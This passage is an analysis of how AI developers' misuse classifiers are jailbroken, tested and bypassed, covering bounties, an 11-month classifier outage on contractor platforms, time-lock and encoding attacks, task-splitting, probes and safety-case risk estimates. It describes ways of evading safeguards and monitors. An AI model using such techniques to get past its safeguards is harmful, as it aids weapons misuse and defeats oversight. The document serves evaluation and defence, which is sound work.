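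This access helps testers find more weaknesses, but it means the time they take is a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would need. Anthropic also doesn't say how many weaknesses the testers found or how long each fix took.

Less detail is public about other developers. AISI has tested GPT-5.6 and expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement. There doesn't appear to be a similar public account of the weaknesses government testers found in Google's classifiers.

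In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, Mowshowitz concludes that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic says it wants its internal red-teamers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

### From a reported break to a new classifier

Developers can't fix a jailbreak until they learn about it. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards. It also paid outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys.

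Offline monitoring checks conversations without delaying the model's answer, so the monitor can be larger and slower than the real-time classifier. Anthropic planned to run its monitors on bounty traffic as well. Because participants report their successes, Anthropic could then measure how many successful attacks the monitors detect.

Monitoring can also show what people try. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case that Ortutay described, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such cases are useful for writing new tests, but they include only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

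Anthropic then triages the jailbreak, considering whether it is public, how many requests it works on and how much of the model's ability it preserves. Anthropic weighs these factors against the resources a fix would need and the disruption to legitimate users.

Developers fix many jailbreaks by retraining the classifier. Anthropic has a language model write variations of the reported attack and adds them to the training data. In 2025, creating a new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could add days.

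In one test, Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier half and a later half, then trained a classifier on variations of the earlier prompts. This cut the success rate of the later prompts from 11% to 0.53%. An attacker who could adapt to the new classifier would probably succeed more often.

Retraining also increased false positives. On a set of difficult biology questions, the rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, an increase of about a fifth. If five successive fixes each had the same proportional effect, the rate would reach about 45%. After every fix, a developer therefore has to test harmless requests as well as the attack the fix was meant to stop. Anthropic thought adding more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably limit the increase.

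### How long does a break stay open?

Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to address. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, which would be up to 73 days a year.

These figures were forecasts. Anthropic's report doesn't include a record of when each jailbreak appeared and when the company fixed it, and no major developer appears to publish one. The June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 is a poor guide, because the model was offline for most of the time before the new classifier was in place.

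A developer's reported repair time can also be accurate but understate the exposure, because it may only count from when the developer hears about a jailbreak. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 50 days and the developer fixes each one five days after hearing about it. If the developer hears immediately, a jailbreak is available 10% of the time. If the developer takes 20 days to hear, each jailbreak works for 25 days, so one is available half the time.

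Anthropic argues that a jailbreak that works only briefly gives limited help to someone building a biological weapon, because a non-expert would probably need guidance over weeks or months. But an attacker could save up questions and ask them all while the jailbreak works. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without the model. The argument is even weaker for cyberattacks, because an exploit written in one afternoon remains useful after the developer fixes the classifier.

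A safeguard may need to last only until attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a jailbreak that goes unfixed for two months after a model's release would undermine the safeguard for a large part of the time when it matters most.

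### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

Even a perfect classifier can't block a request it never receives. If a share c of harmful requests passes through the classifier and its recall on those requests is r, the system catches:

share caught = c × r

With 99% recall and 90% coverage, the system catches about 89% of harmful requests. But an attacker who knows about an unguarded route can send every request through it, and the system will catch none of them.

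Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a large failure of this kind, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports the details. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and assess their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

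The average was about 2,660 exchanges per person, while in Anthropic's threat model a non-expert would need dozens of queries to make progress on a weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the reviewers who might have noticed the problem didn't see the traffic.

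Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message users had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. This is fairly good evidence that contractors didn't make openly harmful requests on a large scale. The review could have missed well-disguised requests, although contractors had less reason to disguise them when no classifier was blocking them.

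Red-teaming the public product couldn't have revealed the gap on the feedback platforms, because the classifiers were running on the public product. In May 2025, the month the gap began, Anthropic said it would keep an inventory of its deployed models and check that their classifiers and monitoring remained in place. The feedback platforms may have been left out of these checks because they weren't customer products.

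Coverage is much easier to test than robustness. A developer can regularly send an obviously prohibited request through every route and confirm that the classifier flags it. The developer can also compare the number of exchanges its models handle with the number its classifiers score. During the 11-month gap, the two daily totals would have differed by about 400,000.

Mowshowitz describes a separate incident in which a few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, and could talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz suspects there is a good chance that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers went around them instead of finding a jailbreak. Technical failures can also leave a model without its classifiers. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that harmful answers given while its output classifiers were down would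 be somewhat worse than an available universal jailbreak.

Some access to models with reduced cyber safeguards is intentional, because outside testers need it to measure the models' capabilities. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Anthropic asks these testers to commit to a set of security practices. The company was also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

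### The November 2026 release pause

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Amodei, explained the decision in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company had also delayed training its next model.

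The pause came three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, whose safeguards Anthropic described as just as strong as the previous model's. The pause is consistent with that description if Anthropic believes that its filters are good enough for Fable 5.2 but would not be for a more capable model. Fable 5.2 remains on sale, so Anthropic still has to find and fix new jailbreaks of its classifiers during the pause.

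## Could any classifier give complete protection?

Better filters may let Anthropic resume its releases, but the company doesn't expect them to stop every attack. When it announced Fable 5's return in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Several researchers have tried to prove something similar about filters, based on how much computing power a filter has and how attackers can divide up a task. It is also often unclear from a request why someone is making it.

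### Filters with less computing power than the model

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a filter that reads only the model's output. Their argument has three premises:

- The model can follow instructions to rewrite its answer in a reversible code.
- The user knows how to reverse the code, but the filter doesn't.
- A coded version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

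Suppose the model outputs a cake recipe. Some code exists that would turn a forbidden text into that recipe, and the filter can't rule out that the user has asked the model to use it. A filter that must never let a forbidden answer through therefore has to block the recipe and, by the same reasoning, every other output.

This standard is too strict to be useful because it makes no distinction between a barely possible disguise and a probable one. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would usually have to choose a code before knowing the answer. Such a code is much more likely to produce gibberish than a recipe, and a filter can block gibberish. Their proof also doesn't cover filters that check the prompt and output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

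*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt filters that run much faster than the model. Developers want a fast filter because one as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would need its own safeguards.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which let someone lock a message quickly so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. In one version, the key to the message is:

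key = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number and t sets the difficulty. "Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Whoever chose the primes can use them to calculate the key quickly. Everyone else is assumed to need t squarings, one after another, which more computers can't speed up.

An attacker can encrypt a harmful request with a key that takes a long series of squarings to compute, then hide the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model extracts the request, does the squarings to decrypt it, and answers it. A filter that doesn't have time to do the squarings can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

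| Premise | Does it hold for deployed classifiers? |
|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Unproven, but a standard assumption in cryptography |
| Users could write a great many different innocent prompts | Yes |
| The filter is much faster than the model | Yes, for small classifiers |
| The model extracts and obeys the hidden request | Not shown for any deployed model |
| The filter can't use the model's internals | Not for probes |

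The fourth premise is the weakest. Ball and colleagues designed a hypothetical model that decodes these prompts, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that some models can't be guarded by a fast prompt filter, but not that Fable or GPT-6 is one of them. They point out that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

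Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters, including some that run for longer than the model. But the proof assumes the harm is hard to recognise from the output, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. It is less relevant to undisguised exploit code or weapons instructions, which an expert can usually recognise.

### Do probes escape the argument?

Probes read the model's activations, so they avoid the main assumption behind these proofs. In Ball and colleagues' example, the model has to unlock the harmful request before answering it. A probe could detect the unlocked request in those activations without doing any of the squarings itself.

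*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tries to extend a cryptographic limit to probes. It argues that if a model misbehaves on a secret set of inputs, no efficient probe can predict which ones. But the proof assumes that probes cannot see inside the part of the model that recognises those inputs, and probes get their advantage from seeing inside the model. For probes with full access, the claim is only a conjecture. The result in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) is similarly restricted, because it no longer holds if testers have a tool for generating the secret inputs.

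Probes still miss some attacks in practice. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long test conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text.

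The researchers also replayed attacks on Beam by Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. But Shade still had at least one unflagged success on 16 of 88 harmful behaviours, down from 77 without the probe. Shade got no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who adapted to it would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their own techniques for Gemini do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

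A probe's training labels also limit it. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label the passages and excluded those it couldn't decide on from both training and testing. The 93.1% therefore leaves out some of the hardest cases. If a disguise led the language model to label harmful passages as harmless, the probe could have learned the same mistake.

It is also unclear how much access to the original computation helps a probe. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a hint or planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the original activations, while others used activations from running a paraphrased or reformatted transcript through the same model. The original activations improved AUROC (the chance that a monitor scores a random positive example above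 a random negative one) by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

Oldfield and colleagues didn't test misuse detection. If their result carries over to it, a probe's main advantage is using a powerful model's understanding with almost no extra computation. That would still answer much of the computational argument, which depends on low-compute filters understanding less than the model. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) methodology paper describes activation monitors as harder to bypass than text filters in many cases, but recommends using both.

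### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

A classifier could judge every exchange correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, whose functions can be harmless by themselves. Someone could request each function in a separate conversation and then assemble the program. Trajectory Labs used a similar approach to get an exploit with Fable 5.1's help.

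The attacker needs to know how to divide the task and put the answers together. Without this condition, the argument would apply even to a model that could output only single letters. Such a model could supply every letter of a weapons manual, but the letters would help only someone who already knew what the manual said.

A weaker AI model can provide some of this knowledge. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that safety-trained models usually refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, and 18.7% with the best jailbreak they tried. When a small open model divided up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

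*Magnet* (2026) found that dividing a task and spreading the parts across sessions worked against some models but made no meaningful difference for others.

Developers can respond by monitoring each user's requests together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them as a group. With the larger of two judges, this raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many more false positives by mixing in harmless requests. The method also works only if the developer can link the requests to one person.

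In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) grouped similar requests from different users to catch attackers who use several accounts. When a group looked suspicious enough, a language model reviewed its requests together. The table compares this method with a monitor that judges each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
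|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The grouped monitor was better in both settings and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. But an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request, even if the attacker had already received useful help. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic, which would make them harder to find. A false positive rate of 1.47% is almost 30 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production cascade flagged, although the two systems cover different domains and kinds of traffic.

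Comparing conversations from many people has other drawbacks. The developer has to store those conversations, and may refuse one person's harmless request because strangers asked for something similar. An attacker can also divide a task between two companies' models, so that neither company receives all the requests.

Developers also cannot give a monitor a complete list of goals to look for. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that no one can know every harmful intention in advance. It also suggests that defenders may have an opportunity, because an agent working through a divided task often does something harmful, such as obtaining credentials, several steps before it finishes.

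### The same request from different people

Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same biology question, and ten of them want to build a weapon. A classifier that reads only the question can block everyone, which stops all ten but also refuses 990 legitimate users. It can allow everyone, which lets all ten get help. If it blocks half at random, it will stop about five of the ten and refuse about 495 legitimate users. However well it is trained, its recall on this question will on average equal its false positive rate.

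Legitimate requests usually include more context than malicious ones, but an attacker can invent that context. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also require dangerous materials. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom.

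Vetted access gives the developer information that isn't in the request. If 900 of the 990 legitimate users and one of the ten attackers pass the checks, answering only vetted users would give a much better result than any classifier could achieve from the question alone. But the other 90 legitimate users, who might fail the checks because they are students or work independently, would get no help.

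Vetting also can't establish what someone will do with an answer, because a biologist with a real job can still intend harm. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program therefore relaxes the biology safeguards for approved users but doesn't remove them.

### Blocking a whole domain

A developer can avoid judging intentions by blocking an entire subject. Anthropic came close to doing this with biology when it launched Fable 5, and said this approach avoided a delay of weeks or months.

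Blocking nearly everything also makes it harder to split a biological task into harmless pieces, because the classifier should block most of them. But some pieces may get through because they look like statistics, programming or a question about laboratory equipment. The classifier also has to recognise biology, so an attacker who hides the subject in a code or a riddle may get past it, as with a narrower classifier.

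It is also unclear where the domain ends. Questions about brewing beer, giving medicine to a dog or writing software to process DNA sequences all involve some biology. Blocking everything that might be related would reduce misses but make the model less useful for cooking, farming and programming.

At its limit, this approach means refusing every request. Glukhov and colleagues describe a slightly less extreme system in which users can choose only from approved prompts and the model can return only approved answers, so it would work like a large lookup table. Even then, the developer would have to check what people could learn by combining the answers, which could take an unreasonable amount of work.

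Anthropic kept its own near-total block for less than two months before the August update narrowed it.

### Raising the cost of an attack

An imperfect safeguard can still make attacks much harder. Ball and colleagues' proof doesn't show how long it would take to find a disguise that works on Fable or GPT-6. Disguises can also make the model's answers worse, and dividing a task takes extra work and some knowledge of the subject.

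Using many accounts doesn't necessarily hide an attacker. Six red-teamers who knew exactly how Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor worked spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that changing file names or vocabulary could sometimes keep related requests out of the same group, and the researchers revised the monitor in response. But the red-teamers tended to reuse versions of the same jailbreak on different accounts, which helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks even though the researchers had designed it for divided tasks.

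Anthropic says it wants to make successful jailbreaks harder to develop, and to find the major ones before malicious actors do. The added difficulty will matter most to people with little time, money or skill. Anthropic also justifies its biology safeguards by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An amateur might be unable to develop a jailbreak that takes an expert several weeks, but a state programme could easily provide the expert and the time.

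## How should a claim about a safeguard be worded and checked?

A classifier that stops an amateur may not stop a state programme, so the claim "our safeguards are robust" means little until the developer says who attacked them, for how long and with what result. The table lists five claims a developer might make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the safeguard | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
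|---|---|---|
| It blocks a known technique | Many attempts with the technique and close variations | Attackers use another technique |
| It flags the harmful examples in a test set | Recall and false positives on labelled examples | Attackers adapt to what it blocks |
| It withstood a stated attacker for a stated effort | Records of the testers' access, hours and results | Real attackers are stronger or more numerous |
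| It keeps expected misuse below a threshold | All of the above, plus estimates of how many people will attack, how long they will persist and how much the model would help them | The estimates are wrong |
| It cannot be broken | A proof that covers every possible attack | Nobody has such a proof |

A claim based on a narrow test is weak even if the percentage is high. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time, which shows only that it blocks a known technique. In 2025, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 examples, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. That is a good result, but the test set covers only 25 questions.

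A low block rate isn't always a failure either. The same classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge, and 72.3% of a virology test. Both tests leave out clearly hazardous questions to avoid spreading dangerous information, so Anthropic didn't expect the classifiers to block everything.

No developer has evidence that its safeguard cannot be broken. If testers find no break in T hours, that rules out only break rates above about 3/T per hour. The impossibility arguments also suggest that at least some designs can be broken. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

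### What a checkable claim includes

A reader needs nine pieces of information to check a claim about robustness.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Domain and scope | A result for cyberattacks may not hold for biology |
| Model and classifier version | Testers may have attacked a different model, as in the public bounty before Fable 5 |
| Traffic covered | The classifier may not run on every product or for every customer |
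| Attacker's access and effort | Ten hours of typing prompts is a weaker test than ten hours of automated search |
| Definition of success | "Universal" can mean all of the test questions or most of them |
| Grader | The developer may reject breaks that testers reported |
| False positives | A classifier that refuses everything is very robust but useless |
| Date | Attackers improve, and other models catch up |
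| Who ran the test | Testers may work for the developer or hope for another contract |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used a reporting standard called STREAM to compare what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about their tests of chemical and biological capability. Safeguards have no equivalent standard, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks, publish false positive rates and report how a model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards. It also recommends separate results for each major way of using a model, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards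 on different platforms.

### "No universal jailbreak"

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of the model "at the time of writing". This wording includes the model and the date but not how hard people had looked, and it depends heavily on what "universal" means.

Counting complete sets of answers in Anthropic's 2025 demonstration gives four universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic counted one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a method that a person can apply to any question with trivial effort and that gets the same answer an unguarded model would give. Probably none of the four would qualify, because even participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three hours of work for the eighth, and most of the answers contained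 less detail than an unguarded model's.

### "Extremely difficult, though not impossible"

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that the evidence suggests jailbreaking its safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". This wording properly avoids claiming complete protection, but "extremely difficult" is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't specify for whom a jailbreak would be difficult. The sentence is in the card's cybersecurity chapter and refers to cyber tests, so it is not evidence about the biology classifiers.

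A claim about a safeguard is more precise when it describes the tests behind it. For example, before September 2026, Trajectory Labs, under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and, by Anthropic's account, found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit without a second model's help. A reader can compare that result with another test, or decide that 74 hours is too little. The statement would be more useful if it also gave the false positive rate of the classifiers attacked.

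Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so the statement would still be true if testers had found several jailbreaks one level lower.

### "Extraordinarily strong"

The most favourable outside assessment of Fable 5 reportedly came from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Anthropic wrote in its June announcement that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't present the phrase as a quotation from CAISI, so it may be the company's own summary.

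The announcement identifies the testers and the model but omits how long they tested, what access they had, what they counted as a break and how many breaks they found. The verdict also covers the old safeguards. It can't mean that nobody could bypass them, because the Amazon researchers already had, although CAISI may have agreed with Anthropic that this bypass was minor.

CAISI is more independent than a contractor. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which had restricted Fable less than three weeks earlier and had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. But the department was also about to lift its restrictions, and a good test result would help justify that. Without the test details, the verdict is modest evidence that the safeguards were good, and it can't be used to estimate how long they would last against a skilled attacker.

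### Statements about other developers' models

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI analysis from early 2025, criticises as vague Meta's statement that it had not detected "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors using its Llama 3.1 model. In the statement, Meta doesn't specify how large an uplift would be meaningful, and "not detected" could describe the result of a thorough test or a very small one.

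OpenAI's 80.6% recall for GPT-5.6's cyber monitors is easier to interpret, because OpenAI names the domain and system and describes the difficult examples it used. The figure measures performance on a test set, so it doesn't show how long the monitors would withstand an attacker. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, CNAS reports that the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak within six hours of red-teaming in April 2026. CNAS gives the tester, model, date and effort, and defines "universal" elsewhere in the article, but it doesn't say what access AISI had.

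Google's public descriptions of its filters mostly show that the filters exist, and contain no claim about robustness that a reader could check against the list.

### When the retelling goes further

Claims often become stronger as other people repeat them. CNAS wrote that Anthropic's method had achieved zero universal jailbreaks "for the first time" in January 2026. Participants in the earlier prototype bounty hadn't found a universal jailbreak either, so the newer result wasn't the first. It was more useful, though, because the prototype refused far too much ordinary traffic.

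People can also name the wrong model when they repeat a claim. Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, wrote that Anthropic claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. Anthropic's claim was about Fable, and it doesn't apply to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

The headline of Schneier's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) would be true whether the jailbreak unblocked routine debugging or ransomware. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* is more careful because it shows that the parties disagreed. But the article's opening sentence describes Anthropic's denial as "underscoring the robustness" of the classifiers, even though a company's denial that one jailbreak was real is no evidence that others would fail.

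### From test results to a claim about risk

None of these statements is about how likely the model is to help someone cause serious harm. To make a claim about that, a developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards control the risk.

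The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) divides the work into five steps. The table shows how Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report fits these steps.

| Step | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve | Put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths from AI help to a weapon |
| Describe the safeguards | Classifiers, offline monitoring, vetted exemptions, bounties, threat intelligence and rapid fixes |
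| Gather evidence | Red-teaming of earlier classifiers, automated tests of the release version and a trial with volunteers |
| Plan to reassess | At least once a year, with corrective action within 30 days of learning about an important change |
| Decide whether the evidence is enough | Anthropic decided that it was |

Anthropic considered reading its own policy as requiring safeguards to be 100% effective, but rejected that requirement as out of proportion to the benefit. It also declined to estimate the risk numerically, because it thought nobody could yet confidently quantify catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons. Its conclusion is therefore weaker than a claim that expected misuse is below a threshold.

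The trial tested how useful a jailbroken model is, which red-teaming usually doesn't establish. Anthropic recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight used only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet search group, while the unguarded model group did significantly better.

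The jailbreak seems to have removed much of the model's usefulness. But the trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less.

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, show how a developer could go on to estimate the risk in numbers. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant keeps the risk from one kind of misuse below a threshold. The argument depends on four main claims:

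- The assistant could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
- The tests give a cautious estimate of how long novices would need to evade the safeguards.
- The developer will improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. Clymer and colleagues support the last one partly by arguing that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. That isn't enough, because a company can also switch off its own safeguards. One of Anthropic's internal settings left the classifiers off on its contractor platforms for 11 months.

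The first claim also limits the case to novices, whom the researchers define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A safety case of this kind doesn't cover a state programme.

To estimate the risk, the developer combines the number of attempts with their chance of success:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

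The safeguards affect the result by slowing people down. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model could get 100 useful answers in 10 weeks and would then have a 5% chance of success. If evading the safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 5 weeks, the novice reaches the same 5% chance after 15 weeks. Anyone who would have given up between week 10 and week 15 never reaches it. The researchers also treat account bans as time lost in getting a new account.

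### A worked example

A simpler version of the calculation shows how the main inputs interact:

extra attacks per year = N × e^(−E/W) × e^(−L/d) × u

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | People who make a serious attempt each year | 100 |
| E | Hours needed to break the safeguard | 50 |
| W | Average hours an attacker is willing to spend on it | 20 |
| L | Days of help needed after the break | 30 |
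| d | Average days before the developer detects the attacker and cuts off access | 20 |
| u | Added chance of success from a jailbroken model | 1 percentage point |

The values are made up, except the 50 hours, which is the average Anthropic reported for the four people who answered every question in its 2025 demonstration. The formula assumes that attackers give up at a constant rate and that the developer detects them at a constant rate.

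About 92 of the 100 attackers give up before they break the safeguard. Of the eight who succeed, fewer than two get 30 days of help before the developer stops them. If that help raises each attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, there are 0.018 extra attacks per year, or about one every 55 years. Without safeguards, if the model raised each attacker's chance by two percentage points, there would be two extra attacks per year.

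The next table makes each input worse by a factor of two, one at a time.

| Change | Attackers who give up | Extra attacks per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.018 | – |
| 200 attackers instead of 100 | 92% | 0.037 | 2.0 times |
| Added success of 2 points instead of 1 | 92% | 0.037 | 2.0 times |
| 15 days of help needed instead of 30 | 92% | 0.039 | 2.1 times |
| 40 days to detection instead of 20 | 92% | 0.039 | 2.1 times |
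| 25 hours to break instead of 50 | 71% | 0.064 | 3.5 times |
| Attackers willing to spend 40 hours instead of 20 | 71% | 0.064 | 3.5 times |

The result depends most on how much effort an attack takes and how long attackers persist. Red-teaming can help estimate the effort but can't show how long a real attacker would persist. Clymer and colleagues would estimate persistence by surveying experts, so one of the two most influential numbers would be a matter of judgement.

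The assumption about persistence also affects how much a better classifier helps. If the effort needed rises from 50 hours to 100, the share of attackers who break the safeguard falls from 8.2% to 0.7%, about a twelfth of what it was. If five of the 100 attackers never give up, the same improvement reduces the share from 12.8% to 5.6%, a drop of a little more than half. An even stronger classifier could not bring the share below 5% unless it became too hard for those five as well.

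The estimate can change more if someone publishes a working jailbreak. Attackers then need almost no effort, none of them give up, and the estimate rises twelvefold to 0.22 extra attacks per year. If all attackers learn of a route with no classifier or monitoring, the estimate returns to two per year, over 100 times the original.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A one-month deadline for fixing the problem would therefore be short enough.

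This reasoning suits biological weapons better than cyberattacks. If an attacker needs only one day of help instead of 30, about 95% of those who break the safeguard will finish before they are detected, compared with 22% in the original example. The researchers acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though it is still useful for showing which assumptions matter. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that linking test results to a risk threshold lets developers make transparent decisions about release. But a developer who reports "one attack every 55 years" without the inputs is asking readers to trust a number that could be ten times larger if one assumption changed.

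### Who runs the tests

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself and hired outside companies to carry out some of the attacks on the model's safeguards. A contractor may hesitate to embarrass a client, although it also needs a reputation for finding problems. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a fixed wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and making sure the contractors own no shares in the developer.

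The bonus has to be large enough to be worth a red-teamer's time. In 2025, Anthropic calculated that its top bounty of $26,000 would pay a skilled red-teamer $520 an hour if they succeeded in 50 hours. In the demonstration, participants spent about 925 hours for each complete set of answers, counting the time of those who failed. At that rate, the same bounty would be worth about $28 an hour.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for contracts, but they need access to unreleased models and safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to give US government partners early access to both when a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to share new safeguards for independent testing after a significant jailbreak, and to provide staff and computing power. Without a reliable process for such access and testing, officials have to improvise.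 SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that concerns about Fable's safeguards reached the government through informal channels.

Independent testers also need permission to publish unfavourable results. The public learned of outside findings on Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's system card, after Anthropic had reviewed the 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's explanations are detailed and may well be right, but readers can't check them against the transcripts.

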